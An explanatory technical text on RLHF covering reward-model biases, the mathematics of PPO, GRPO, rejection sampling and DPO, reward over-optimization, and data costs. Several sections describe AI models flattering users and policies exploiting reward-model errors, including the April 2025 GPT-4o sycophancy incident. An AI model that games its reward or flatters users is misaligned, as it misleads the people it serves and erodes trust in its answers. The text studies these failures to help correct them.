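| WebGPT: human choices between answers | 0.72 | −0.13 | 61.5% | 52.6% |
| Stack Exchange: users' upvotes | 0.55 | −0.09 | 70.0% | 61.9% |
| RLCD: pairs generated by a language model | 0.67 | 0.62 | 80.0% | 73.1% |

Balancing removed the correlation in two cases but lowered accuracy in all three. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model was barely better than chance, which suggests that the original model had learned little besides length. Data augmentation worked better, cutting the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.43 without lowering accuracy. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) describes combining balanced sampling with a length penalty in the reward model's loss.

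Developers have since curated their data to discourage wordiness, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words on average) and a padded correct answer of nearly 480 words. A reward model without a length bias would score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often, whether or not the correct answer was padded. An older model favoured the padded answers, while several newer ones penalized them and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

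The same study found that reward models were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. To correct this, the researchers calculated the average difference between a reward model's internal activations on hedged and direct answers, then removed the component in that direction before the model computed its score. This reduced the biases related to length and uncertainty without significantly lowering accuracy on a general test.

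#### Lists, jargon and vagueness

Length is only one surface feature that can affect scores. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also covers paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words copied from the prompt. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons used to train reward models. When only one of the two answers contained a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

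To separate these features from quality, the researchers rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible, then compared people's choices with those of reward models. Both favoured lists, and their choices differed on only about 15% of those pairs. On jargon and vagueness, their choices differed more than half the time, and the models favoured both features much more than people did.

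Bharadwaj and colleagues then added training pairs in which the exaggerated answer was labeled as the worse one. Average disagreement with the human majority across all five features fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%, and accuracy on a general benchmark stayed about the same.

#### Corrections that move the problem

Length, confidence and agreement with the user often occur together in preferred answers, so many reward functions can explain the same choices. If developers remove one feature from the reward, the policy may exploit another. Lamparth and colleagues penalized length during reinforcement learning and got shorter answers, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. They reviewed 30 published corrections and found none with enough evidence to show that it had removed one bias without creating another. They recommend optimizing models against the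 corrected reward and checking several features of their answers, since accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons cannot reveal the problem.

### The preference for agreement

Annotators may also reward an answer for agreeing with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this tendency in 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public data set from Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and fitted a statistical model to predict the annotators' choices from these features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer annotators preferred. But no single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and annotators also rewarded truthful answers.

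The researchers also wrote prompts around 266 misconceptions and compared answers that persuasively agreed with the user to answers that corrected the mistake. The reward model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained on a mixture of human and AI judgements, scored agreement above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above agreement, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored agreement higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They couldn't look anything up, and the answers that agreed with the user were the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts, so the test was harder than ordinary annotation. Still, the results show that collecting more judgements from non-experts may not solve the problem.

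However, agreement is often the right response, so a count of how often the more agreeable answer won includes cases where the user was correct. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to judge how much each answer validated the user and whether the user's claim deserved validation. The table shows how often the more agreeable answer won minus how often it lost, as a share of comparisons.

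| Data set | Who compares the answers | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers imagining that they wrote the request | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public site for comparing models | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators from five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is small, and in many cases it is strongest where agreement is appropriate. This counts against the simple theory that models flatter people because annotators generally like flattery. Chatbot Arena is a clear exception. On moral and interpersonal claims, its users strongly favoured answers that validated them when they were wrong. In experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants also placed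 more trust in a sycophantic model's competence and morals.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the instructions and the annotator's role explain part of the difference between the data sets. Someone voting for a favourite answer may judge differently from someone taking part in a study of values. The prompts and answers also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the role. The researchers recommend recruiting more representative annotators and checking the balance of the data separately for valid and invalid claims. Otherwise, a reward model trained on many cases of justified agreement could learn that agreement is good in general.

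Sycophancy is harder to correct in a trained reward model than a preference for length. Fein and colleagues found that removing a single direction from the model's activations did not work well for sycophancy, probably because whether agreement is appropriate depends on what the user has claimed. Sharma and colleagues had some success with a simpler method. Before each conversation that the reward model scored, they added a request for truthful answers and the assistant's agreement to give them. The reward model then selected less sycophantic answers.

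## Training the model against the comparisons

The next step is to train the policy to give high-scoring answers more often. PPO and rejection sampling do this with the reward model's scores, while DPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons. PPO and DPO share an objective, which increases with reward and decreases with distance from the SFT model.

### The objective and its optimum

For a given prompt, let π₀(y) be the SFT model's probability of giving answer y, π(y) the policy's probability and r(y) the reward. The objective is

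J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

where both sums run over all possible answers. The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the KL divergence of the policy from the SFT model.

To find the policy that maximizes J, define

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π₀(y)) + β log Z

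Substituting this for r(y) in the objective cancels π₀ and leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so J is highest when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore each answer's SFT probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose the SFT model gives one of three answers to the moon-landing prompt. A is dull, B is clear and C is excellent but rare.

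| | SFT model | Reward | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Probability of B | 0.29 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Probability of C | 0.01 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.59 |
| Expected reward | 0.32 | | 0.82 | 2.07 |
| KL divergence from the SFT model | 0 | | 0.30 | 2.21 |

At β = 1, the multipliers for A, B and C are 1, 2.72 and 20.1. Multiplying them by the SFT probabilities gives 0.70, 0.79 and 0.20, and dividing each product by their sum, 1.69, gives the probabilities in the table. Halving β squares every multiplier, so C's rises from about 20 to 403. An answer with an SFT probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward, which helps explain why the supervised stage comes first.

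### PPO

Nobody can calculate π* directly for a language model, because Z is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ answers of 100 tokens. PPO instead moves the policy towards the optimum in many small steps, using answers that the policy samples along the way:

1. The policy generates an answer to each prompt in a batch. Stiennon and colleagues used batches of 256 or 512 and about a million answers in total.
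2. The reward model scores each finished answer, and the program applies the KL penalty token by token.
3. A value model predicts, at each token, how much reward is still to come. The advantage of a token is roughly how much better things turned out than the value model predicted.
4. Gradient steps raise the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lower the probability of tokens with a negative one.
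5. After a few passes over the batch (four in the summarization study), the program discards the answers and the policy generates new ones.

During those passes the policy is already changing, so the answers come from a slightly outdated version of it. PPO therefore limits how much one batch can change each token's probability. Let ρ be the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy sampled it, and let A be its advantage. As *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) sets out, PPO maximizes the average of

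min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where "clip" keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2 and a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.20, the incentive to raise it disappears at 0.24. For a negative advantage, the incentive to lower it disappears at 0.16. The limit starts afresh with each batch, so the policy can still travel a long way over thousands of batches. The KL penalty is what discourages that.

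The value model increases the computation PPO needs and makes it harder to set up. Ouyang and colleagues initialized their value model from the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues found that giving the value model its own weights, instead of sharing the policy's, led to higher rewards, because early value updates to shared weights could damage what the policy had learned in pretraining.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used variant, does not use a value model. The policy generates several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If a group contains A, B and C once each, with rewards of 0, 1 and 3, the average reward is 1.33 and the advantages are −1.33, −0.33 and 1.67.

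### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling needs no reinforcement learning algorithm. Developers draw n answers to each prompt, keep the one with the highest score and fine-tune the model on it with the ordinary supervised loss. They can then repeat the procedure with the new model. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) groups published versions such as RAFT and ReST under methods that resemble supervised fine-tuning. Developers can also use best-of-n sampling, which skips the fine-tuning and picks the best of n answers each time a user asks something.

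With eight draws from the SFT model in the example, the highest-scoring answer is A only if all eight are A, which happens 6% of the time. It is C if at least one C appears, which happens 8% of the time, and B in the remaining 86%. Best-of-n sampling depends only on the order of the scores. If the reward model gave C a score of 300 instead of 3, the result would be the same, whereas the model that maximizes the KL-penalized objective would give C almost all the probability. Best-of-n sampling is therefore less sensitive to exaggerated scores, though it still fails if the reward model ranks a bad answer first.

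Best-of-n sampling also limits how far the output distribution can move from the SFT model, since no answer can become more than n times as likely as before. If no two answers tie, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.2 for 8 draws, 3.2 for 64 and 5.2 for 512. Each doubling of n adds less than 0.7, so moving further soon takes many more draws.

### DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived DPO from the same optimum. The rearranged formula above expresses an answer's reward through its probabilities, except for the term β log Z, which nobody can calculate. But Z is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels out of the difference between two rewards. For a winning answer w and a losing answer l,

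r(w) − r(l) = β log(π*(w) / π₀(w)) − β log(π*(l) / π₀(l))

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that an annotator prefers w is σ of this difference. Replacing π* with the policy being trained gives a loss that needs only the comparisons and two sets of probabilities:

loss = −log σ(β log(π(w) / π₀(w)) − β log(π(l) / π₀(l)))

This is the reward model's loss with β log(π/π₀) in place of the score. Rafailov and colleagues call that quantity the implicit reward. In the example, the implicit rewards of A, B and C at the β = 1 optimum are −0.52, 0.48 and 2.48. Each is the original reward minus 0.52, so the differences between them are unchanged.

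For each comparison, a DPO step computes the probability of each answer under the policy and under the SFT model. The two models are identical at the start, so all implicit rewards are zero and each comparison has a loss of 0.69. The gradient raises the winner's log-probability and lowers the loser's. As in reward-model training, the gradient is larger when the judgement was less expected. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

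A common value of β is 0.1. For the model to predict that w wins 73% of the time, the implicit rewards must differ by 1, so the logarithms of the probability ratios must differ by 10. The ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's then grows by a factor of about 22,000. For two answers of 100 tokens, it is enough to raise each of the winner's token probabilities by about 5% and lower each of the loser's by about as much.

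Because the loss depends only on the difference between the winner and the loser, it can improve while both answers become less likely, as long as the loser's probability falls faster. The lost probability then goes to answers that nobody compared. Some developers add the supervised loss on the winner to guard against this. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, found no benefit from this on mathematics problems, where the winners' probabilities had not fallen much.

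DPO also assumes that the compared answers came from the model it starts from. If a developer uses a public data set whose answers came from an unavailable model, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning a model on the winning answers and using the result as π₀.

### What each method needs

| | PPO | Rejection sampling | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reward model | Yes | Yes | No |
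| Models in use during updates | Policy, SFT model, reward model, value model | Policy | Policy, SFT model |
| New answers from the policy | In every batch | Before each round | None in the original version |
| Learns from bad answers | Yes | No, it discards them | Yes |
| Limit on distance from the SFT model | β and the length of training | n and the number of rounds | β and the length of training |

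PPO takes a lot of compute because of the extra models and the sampling. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days of reinforcement learning for a model with 6.7 billion parameters. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) estimates that PPO takes four to eight times as much training compute as the simpler methods.

In theory, PPO and DPO lead to the same policy if the Bradley–Terry model holds, the comparisons cover the possible answers well and training finds the exact optimum. With a limited data set, they can differ considerably. DPO directly adjusts the probabilities only of answers in its data, though this also affects other answers. A mistaken judgement acts directly on the policy, which matters when judges are unreliable. In PPO, the reward model scores the policy's current answers. This lets training explore, but it also exposes the reward model to answers unlike any in its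 training data.

### Comparisons of their results

Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarizing and answering single questions, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* describes mixed results from two later studies, both from 2024. Xu and colleagues found PPO better when they tuned it carefully. Ivison and colleagues found that DPO could match PPO given good comparisons, and that better data improved results by 8%, while switching from DPO to PPO improved them by 2.5%.

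Lanchantin and colleagues tested whether the difference comes from the loss function or from the age of the answers. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on answers from the model before training (offline), from a copy refreshed every few updates, or from the current model (online). For ordinary user requests, a reward model picked the best and worst answers to form each pair. For mathematics, an automatic check separated right answers from wrong ones. They evaluated performance on user requests with AlpacaEval, a standard test, using GPT-4 as the judge and adjusting for length.

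| Training method | AlpacaEval win rate | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Offline DPO | 53.2% | 53.7% |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 81.6% | 57.2% |
| Online DPO | 83.1% | 58.7% |
| GRPO | 75.2% | 58.1% |

On-policy data made much more difference than the choice between DPO and GRPO, and the answers did not have to come from the very latest version of the model. But both judges were language models, and one could label new answers at almost no cost. A developer who relies on human annotators would have to pay for new comparisons each time the model changed.

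Researchers have also proposed many variants of the DPO loss. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 20 versions of the loss, including the original, and repeated each run five times. None of the variants was significantly better than the original after correcting for the number of tests. The best one averaged 53.9% on school mathematics problems, compared with 49.8% for DPO. With only five runs per version, the study could easily have missed a moderate gain.

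One variant, SimPO, was significantly worse, at 38.2%. SimPO drops the SFT model from the loss and divides each log-probability by the answer's length. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* recommends it as the default for most users and reports that it consistently outperforms DPO. Model size may explain part of the disagreement, since SimPO came first in Li's test of a 7-billion-parameter model, scoring 85.8% against DPO's 83.9%. Part of that lead reflects how well the answers followed the expected format.

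Li's training pairs came from a model's own attempts at mathematics problems, so the rankings may not carry over to human comparisons, and they did not carry over even to other tests. At 1.5 billion parameters, models trained with five methods differed by 19.3 points on the kind of problem they had trained on, but by only about half a point on harder mathematics and on general reasoning.

### Over-optimization

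Too much training with any of these methods can make a model's outputs worse. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarization policies against an early reward model, each with a weaker KL penalty, and asked annotators to compare the results with Reddit users' own summaries. With light training, annotators liked the policies' summaries more. As the penalty weakened further, the preference predicted by the reward model kept rising, but the annotators' actual preference fell.

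Small changes in β had large effects. Lowering it from 0.10 to 0.05 increased the KL divergence from 3.8 to 19.0. At a divergence of about 250, the text was barely readable. One man summarized his own post by saying he was 28, lived in San Jose and wanted to learn gymnastics. The over-optimized policy's summary began: "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons".

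Part of the explanation is that choosing answers with high scores also selects for scoring errors in their favour. If each score is the answer's true quality plus a random error, and the two are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, only half of any gain in score is a gain in quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that this effect alone cannot produce the later decline, because quality would still rise with the score, at half the rate. To explain the decline, either the errors must be distributed differently or the relation between score and quality must change as training leads the policy to produce unfamiliar text.

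#### Measuring the peak

Human judgements are too expensive for mapping these curves in detail, so Gao and colleagues replaced the annotators with a large reward model. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller reward models on the labels, optimized policies against them and checked the results with the gold model. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score closely followed

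- d(a − b d) for best-of-n sampling
- d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning

The coefficients a and b depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b). If a were 1 and b were 0.2, the score would peak at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, and the gain would fall back to zero at a KL divergence of 25. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

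Larger reward models gave higher peak gold scores. More comparisons also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons brought a substantial improvement, but going over the same comparisons four times brought none. A larger policy gained less from the training, probably because its answers were better to begin with. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's.

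Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same reward, as Stiennon and colleagues had also found. A KL divergence that is safe for one method can therefore be excessive for another.

The KL penalty helped less than its usual justification suggests, because policies trained with and without it had the same gold score at a given KL divergence. The penalty only stopped the policy at a lower divergence, so stopping training early would have worked as well. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

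#### Over-optimization without a reward model

DPO shows the same pattern, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 to compare answers from models trained with DPO and similar methods with human-written ones. As KL divergence increased, the win rates rose and then fell, and the formula for reinforcement learning fitted them well. Penalizing length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but did not prevent over-optimization, and may have made it worse.

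#### How much optimization the data can support

More comparisons should allow more optimization, but Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how much. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence.

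The quality of each answer is assumed to be an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of N draws exceeds the mean by at most about σ√(2 log N). Since M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, training on them can gain no more than choosing the best of those 2M. Separately, a policy with a KL divergence of K from one that ignores quality can gain at most σ√(2K). Noise in the comparisons lowers the gain but does not change the form of the rule.

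K should therefore grow with the logarithm of M. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 justifies about 2.3 more units of KL divergence and raises the attainable gain by around 12%. A larger increase in KL divergence risks over-optimization. The formula does not show how far quality would then fall, because it describes the best achievable result.

Real reward models also learn from similarities between answers, which the theory leaves out. Aouad and colleagues still found that the rule accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. A 70-billion-parameter reward model replaced human annotators in these experiments, so nobody has yet tested the rule on human judgements at this scale.

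### Loss of variety

The objective scores each answer separately, so it doesn't reward the model for varying its answers. Only the KL penalty preserves variety, and β sets how strongly. In the example with three answers, lowering β to 0.25 would give C a probability of 0.99. That may be fine for a factual question, but a user who asks for ten story ideas would get much the same idea ten times.

The over-optimized summaries are an extreme case. All eight published examples contain the phrase "negatively effecting", although the posts are about subjects as different as a broken fridge and a secretive girlfriend.

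Lanchantin and colleagues tracked a milder form of the problem by measuring entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it is nearly certain of one. Entropy fell sharply during online training on mathematics, with both DPO and GRPO. It fell less on ordinary requests, perhaps because a reward model gives graded scores instead of a simple right or wrong. Adding an entropy bonus to the loss did not reliably keep entropy stable. Entropy is an indirect measure, though, since a model can vary its wording while repeating the same few ideas.

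### Losses on other tasks

Training on one set of prompts can also make a model worse at other tasks. After training with PPO on customers' prompts, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 at answering questions about a passage, choosing a plausible continuation of a text and translating from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax" and worried that it would encourage people to use more capable but less well-behaved models.

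Their remedy of mixing in some of GPT-3's original training text adds a term to the objective:

expected reward − β × KL divergence + γ × expected log-probability of pretraining text

With a suitable γ, performance dropped less on every test, and annotators' preferences hardly changed. The model outperformed GPT-3 at choosing continuations but still did worse than it on the questions about passages and on translation.

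Increasing β instead of adding the pretraining term greatly reduced the reward and never fully restored performance on the questions about passages. Measuring the KL divergence from GPT-3 instead of the SFT model gave similar results. The KL penalty probably worked less well because it applies only to the policy's answers to its training prompts. Unlike the pretraining term, it does not directly restrain changes on other kinds of text.

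Mixing in other rewards can also help. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained their model only on ordinary requests, its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on requests and mathematics together brought it to 57.3% instead. When they trained on one after the other, accuracy was 54.7% with mathematics last but 33.3% with mathematics first, so the later training on requests had removed the gain.

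### The April 2025 update to ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, flatter its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, and their relative weights shape the result. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to answers. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also believes that the users' ratings probably increased the flattery by favouring agreeable answers.

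Adding users' ratings to the main reward signal can reverse a ranking even when the ratings have a small weight. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 2 and a flattering one 1, while users' ratings give them 0 and 3. If the ratings are weighted more than a third as heavily as the main signal, the flattering answer gets the higher total, and reinforcement learning makes such answers more common.

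OpenAI's checks before the release did not prevent the problem. The automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the users' reactions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

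The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving and changed its standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The incident resembles over-optimization in that a measure of approval improved while the answers got worse. But the main fault seems to have been the choice of rewards, and nothing in OpenAI's account indicates that it trained the model for too long or with too weak a KL penalty. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the effects of the changes. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, more simply blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The company said it would add tests for sycophancy and would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even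 when users' ratings were good.

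## What demonstrations and comparisons cost, and how to split a budget

Demonstrations are much cheaper than human comparisons when they already exist or a language model can write them. But when a developer pays experts to write them, one demonstration can cost far more than one comparison.

### Demonstrations that already exist

The demonstrations for the 2020 summarization study cost almost nothing, because Reddit users had already written them. People who write long posts there often add a short summary marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). Other researchers had collected about 3 million of these posts.

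Stiennon and colleagues filtered the collection with simple rules. They removed duplicates, posts longer than 512 tokens, posts on subjects such as suicide, and posts from forums that a general reader might not understand. That left 287,790 posts. They then dropped posts whose summaries contained too much profanity, began with a word such as "Edit", or were shorter than 24 tokens or longer than 48. This left 123,169 posts with their summaries.

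The remaining demonstrations were still noisy. Reddit users had written them for each other, not to show a model how to summarize, and about two-thirds of the posts were about relationships. The rules did remove some bad writing, though. The team's reward model scored the discarded summaries more than 0.5 points lower on average, and a gap of 0.5 means the higher-scoring summary should win about 62% of comparisons.

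The comparisons took far more work. The team released 64,832 of them, and collecting the data took thousands of annotator hours. Even 2,000 hours would average almost two minutes per comparison. The researchers also spent a lot of time training annotators, answering their questions and checking their work.

For a fair test, annotators would have had to spend as much time writing careful demonstrations as they spent comparing summaries. The team decided this was too expensive, so its results show only that comparisons improved a model trained on scraped demonstrations. Nobody knows whether the annotators would have helped as much by writing summaries themselves.

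### Demonstrations written to order

When no suitable text exists, developers have to pay for the time people spend writing answers. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows an unemployed writer who joined a project at Mercor, which sells training data. Several hundred people were inventing questions a user might ask a chatbot. For each question, they wrote an ideal answer and then a detailed list of criteria for a good one. Each task took several hours.

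The writer found Mercor through an advertisement for copywriting work starting at $45 an hour. At that rate, a three-hour task costs $135 in wages, which covers the question and the criteria as well as the demonstration.

Wages vary widely. On December 5, 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* gave a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates, with typical rates between $35 and $150. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the same site, lists $24 an hour on one platform and $300 on another for work in law, medicine and finance open to US residents. Recruiters have offered lawyers up to $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

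Academic estimates are much lower. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) estimates that a human-written example costs $0.50 to $1.00, a figure taken from a 2021 paper on benchmarks. At $50 an hour, $1 buys 72 seconds of work, so the estimate can only apply to short answers from low-paid workers.

Language models have made most demonstrations cheap again. In early 2025, Raghavendra and colleagues paid about $0.0023 for each worked solution that GPT-4o wrote to a school mathematics problem. According to Lambert, strong models now write better answers than most people can provide at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. He explains in *Lecture 7* that using models to write demonstrations became practical only with models at the level of GPT-4. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were not reliable enough.

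### The price of a comparison

Published prices for human comparisons are few and mostly old. Raghavendra and colleagues cite $0.67 per comparison, which Google researchers paid through Google Cloud's annotation service. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, assume $1.30, which they calculated by dividing a 2022 project's crowdworker costs of at least $60,000 by the number of samples. In that project people tried to provoke a model into harmful answers, so the figure is only a rough guide to the price of a comparison.

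Long answers take longer to compare. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators needed 419 seconds to choose between two long answers to a difficult question. At $50 an hour, one such comparison costs $5.82. Three hours of writing at the same wage would cost $150, about 26 times as much.

AI feedback is usually much cheaper than human feedback. GPT-4o's judgements cost Raghavendra and colleagues about $0.0011 each. Banerjee and colleagues paid $0.010 for each AI-generated pair of answers to general requests and $0.019 for each pair of summaries, at July 2026 prices.

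Nearly all of that money paid for judging. A model with 8 billion parameters wrote more than 105,000 conversations, each ending in two candidate answers, for about $16. A model with 32 billion parameters then judged each pair 32 times to reduce noise, which cost $1,053. Even one judgement per pair cost about twice as much as writing the conversation. Demonstrations can therefore be cheaper than comparisons when models supply both, although the GPT-4o prices suggest the opposite.

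The cost of AI labels also depends on the model. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates that labeling the opinions in a text costs at most $0.0025 per example with a self-hosted model, but about $0.36 with GPT-5.2 Pro. Three separate annotations by crowdworkers cost a total of £0.41 per example.

| Data | Price per item | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit users' summaries | Close to zero | Existing posts, filtered with simple rules |
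| Short human demonstration | $0.50–1.00 | 2021 estimate |
| Commissioned answer with grading criteria | $135 | Three hours at $45 |
| Demonstration by GPT-4o | $0.0023 | Mathematics solutions, early 2025 |
| Human comparison | $0.67–1.30 | Google Cloud price; estimate from 2022 crowd costs |
| Human comparison of long answers | $5.82 | 419 seconds at $50 an hour |
| Comparison by GPT-4o | $0.0011 | Mathematics solutions, early 2025 |
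| AI-made pair with 32 judgements | $0.010–0.019 | July 2026 prices |

The wage-based figures leave out the vendor's margin and any work the developer discards. Lambert describes a small contract for human comparisons as costing about $500,000 over six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The developer and the vendor first agree on long, detailed instructions. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that developers throw out much of the first batches because the two sides are still working out what they want. Developers hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week.

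### Why comparisons stay expensive

A developer who switches to a new base model can reuse old demonstrations, because the supervised stage works on answers from any source. But comparisons are most useful when they involve answers like those the current model gives. For example, early comparisons might teach a model not to answer the moon-landing prompt with a list of exercises. Once it has stopped doing that, more comparisons involving such lists won't help it choose between a clear explanation and a slightly confusing one.

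Lambert calls such data on-policy loosely, meaning that the answers come from the current family of models but not necessarily the latest version. Developers therefore buy comparisons in rounds, as Meta did for Llama 2. Each round has to fit the vendor's schedule as well as the developer's, and in popular subjects such as mathematics and coding, the developer must book annotators weeks ahead. If the training system isn't ready when a batch arrives, the data may be out of date before anyone can use them. Lambert thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on comparisons that never contribute to a finished model.

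Comparisons can quickly become outdated as the models change. In the summarization study, Stiennon and colleagues kept retraining their models as comparisons came in, and trained each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. By the end, only about 27% of the comparisons included an answer from the final SFT models or from a policy built on them. The others covered answers from earlier models and from Reddit users, though they may still have helped the reward model.

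Comparisons also become harder as the model improves. The researchers' easiest pairs, with 80% agreement, compared an SFT model's summary with the Reddit user's own. Their hardest pairs, with 65% agreement, compared two summaries from the same policy after reinforcement learning. An annotator reads just as much text in both cases, but judgements of the harder pairs are less reliable.

#### The information in one comparison

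Information theory gives a way to measure this loss. If two answers are equally likely to be the better one, learning for certain which is better provides one bit of information.

An annotator's judgement provides less, because it may be wrong. Assume that every annotator is right with the same probability q and that their mistakes are independent. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

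agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

For an agreement of 73%, the average that Stiennon and colleagues estimated for their training data, q is (1 + √(2 × 0.73 − 1))/2, or about 0.84. The uncertainty that remains after one judgement is

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

which is about 0.64 bits. The comparison has therefore provided about 0.36 bits.

| Summaries compared | Agreement | Chance that one annotator is right | Information |
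|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model's and Reddit user's | 80% | 89% | 0.49 bits |
| Average of the training data | 73% | 84% | 0.36 bits |
| Two from one policy after reinforcement learning | 65% | 77% | 0.23 bits |

At 0.36 bits each, all 64,832 comparisons provide about 23,600 bits, or just under 3 kilobytes. At $0.67 per comparison, one bit costs about $1.84.

A comparison provides even less information if its result is easy to predict. If a reward model assigns a well-calibrated 90% probability to one answer being better, a label from an annotator who is 84% accurate adds only about 0.14 bits. The most informative comparisons are those that the reward model can't predict but people can judge reliably.

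A demonstration contains more bits than a comparison, but many of those bits are about wording. The untrained model gave the three-word demonstration "Cold grey rock" a probability of 0.08, so the demonstration contains about 3.6 bits, ten times as many as an average comparison. Most of these bits only distinguish it from other acceptable answers, such as "Cold dusty rock". The fraction of a bit in a comparison is directly about which answer is better, so a count of bits can't show which kind of data is the better purchase.

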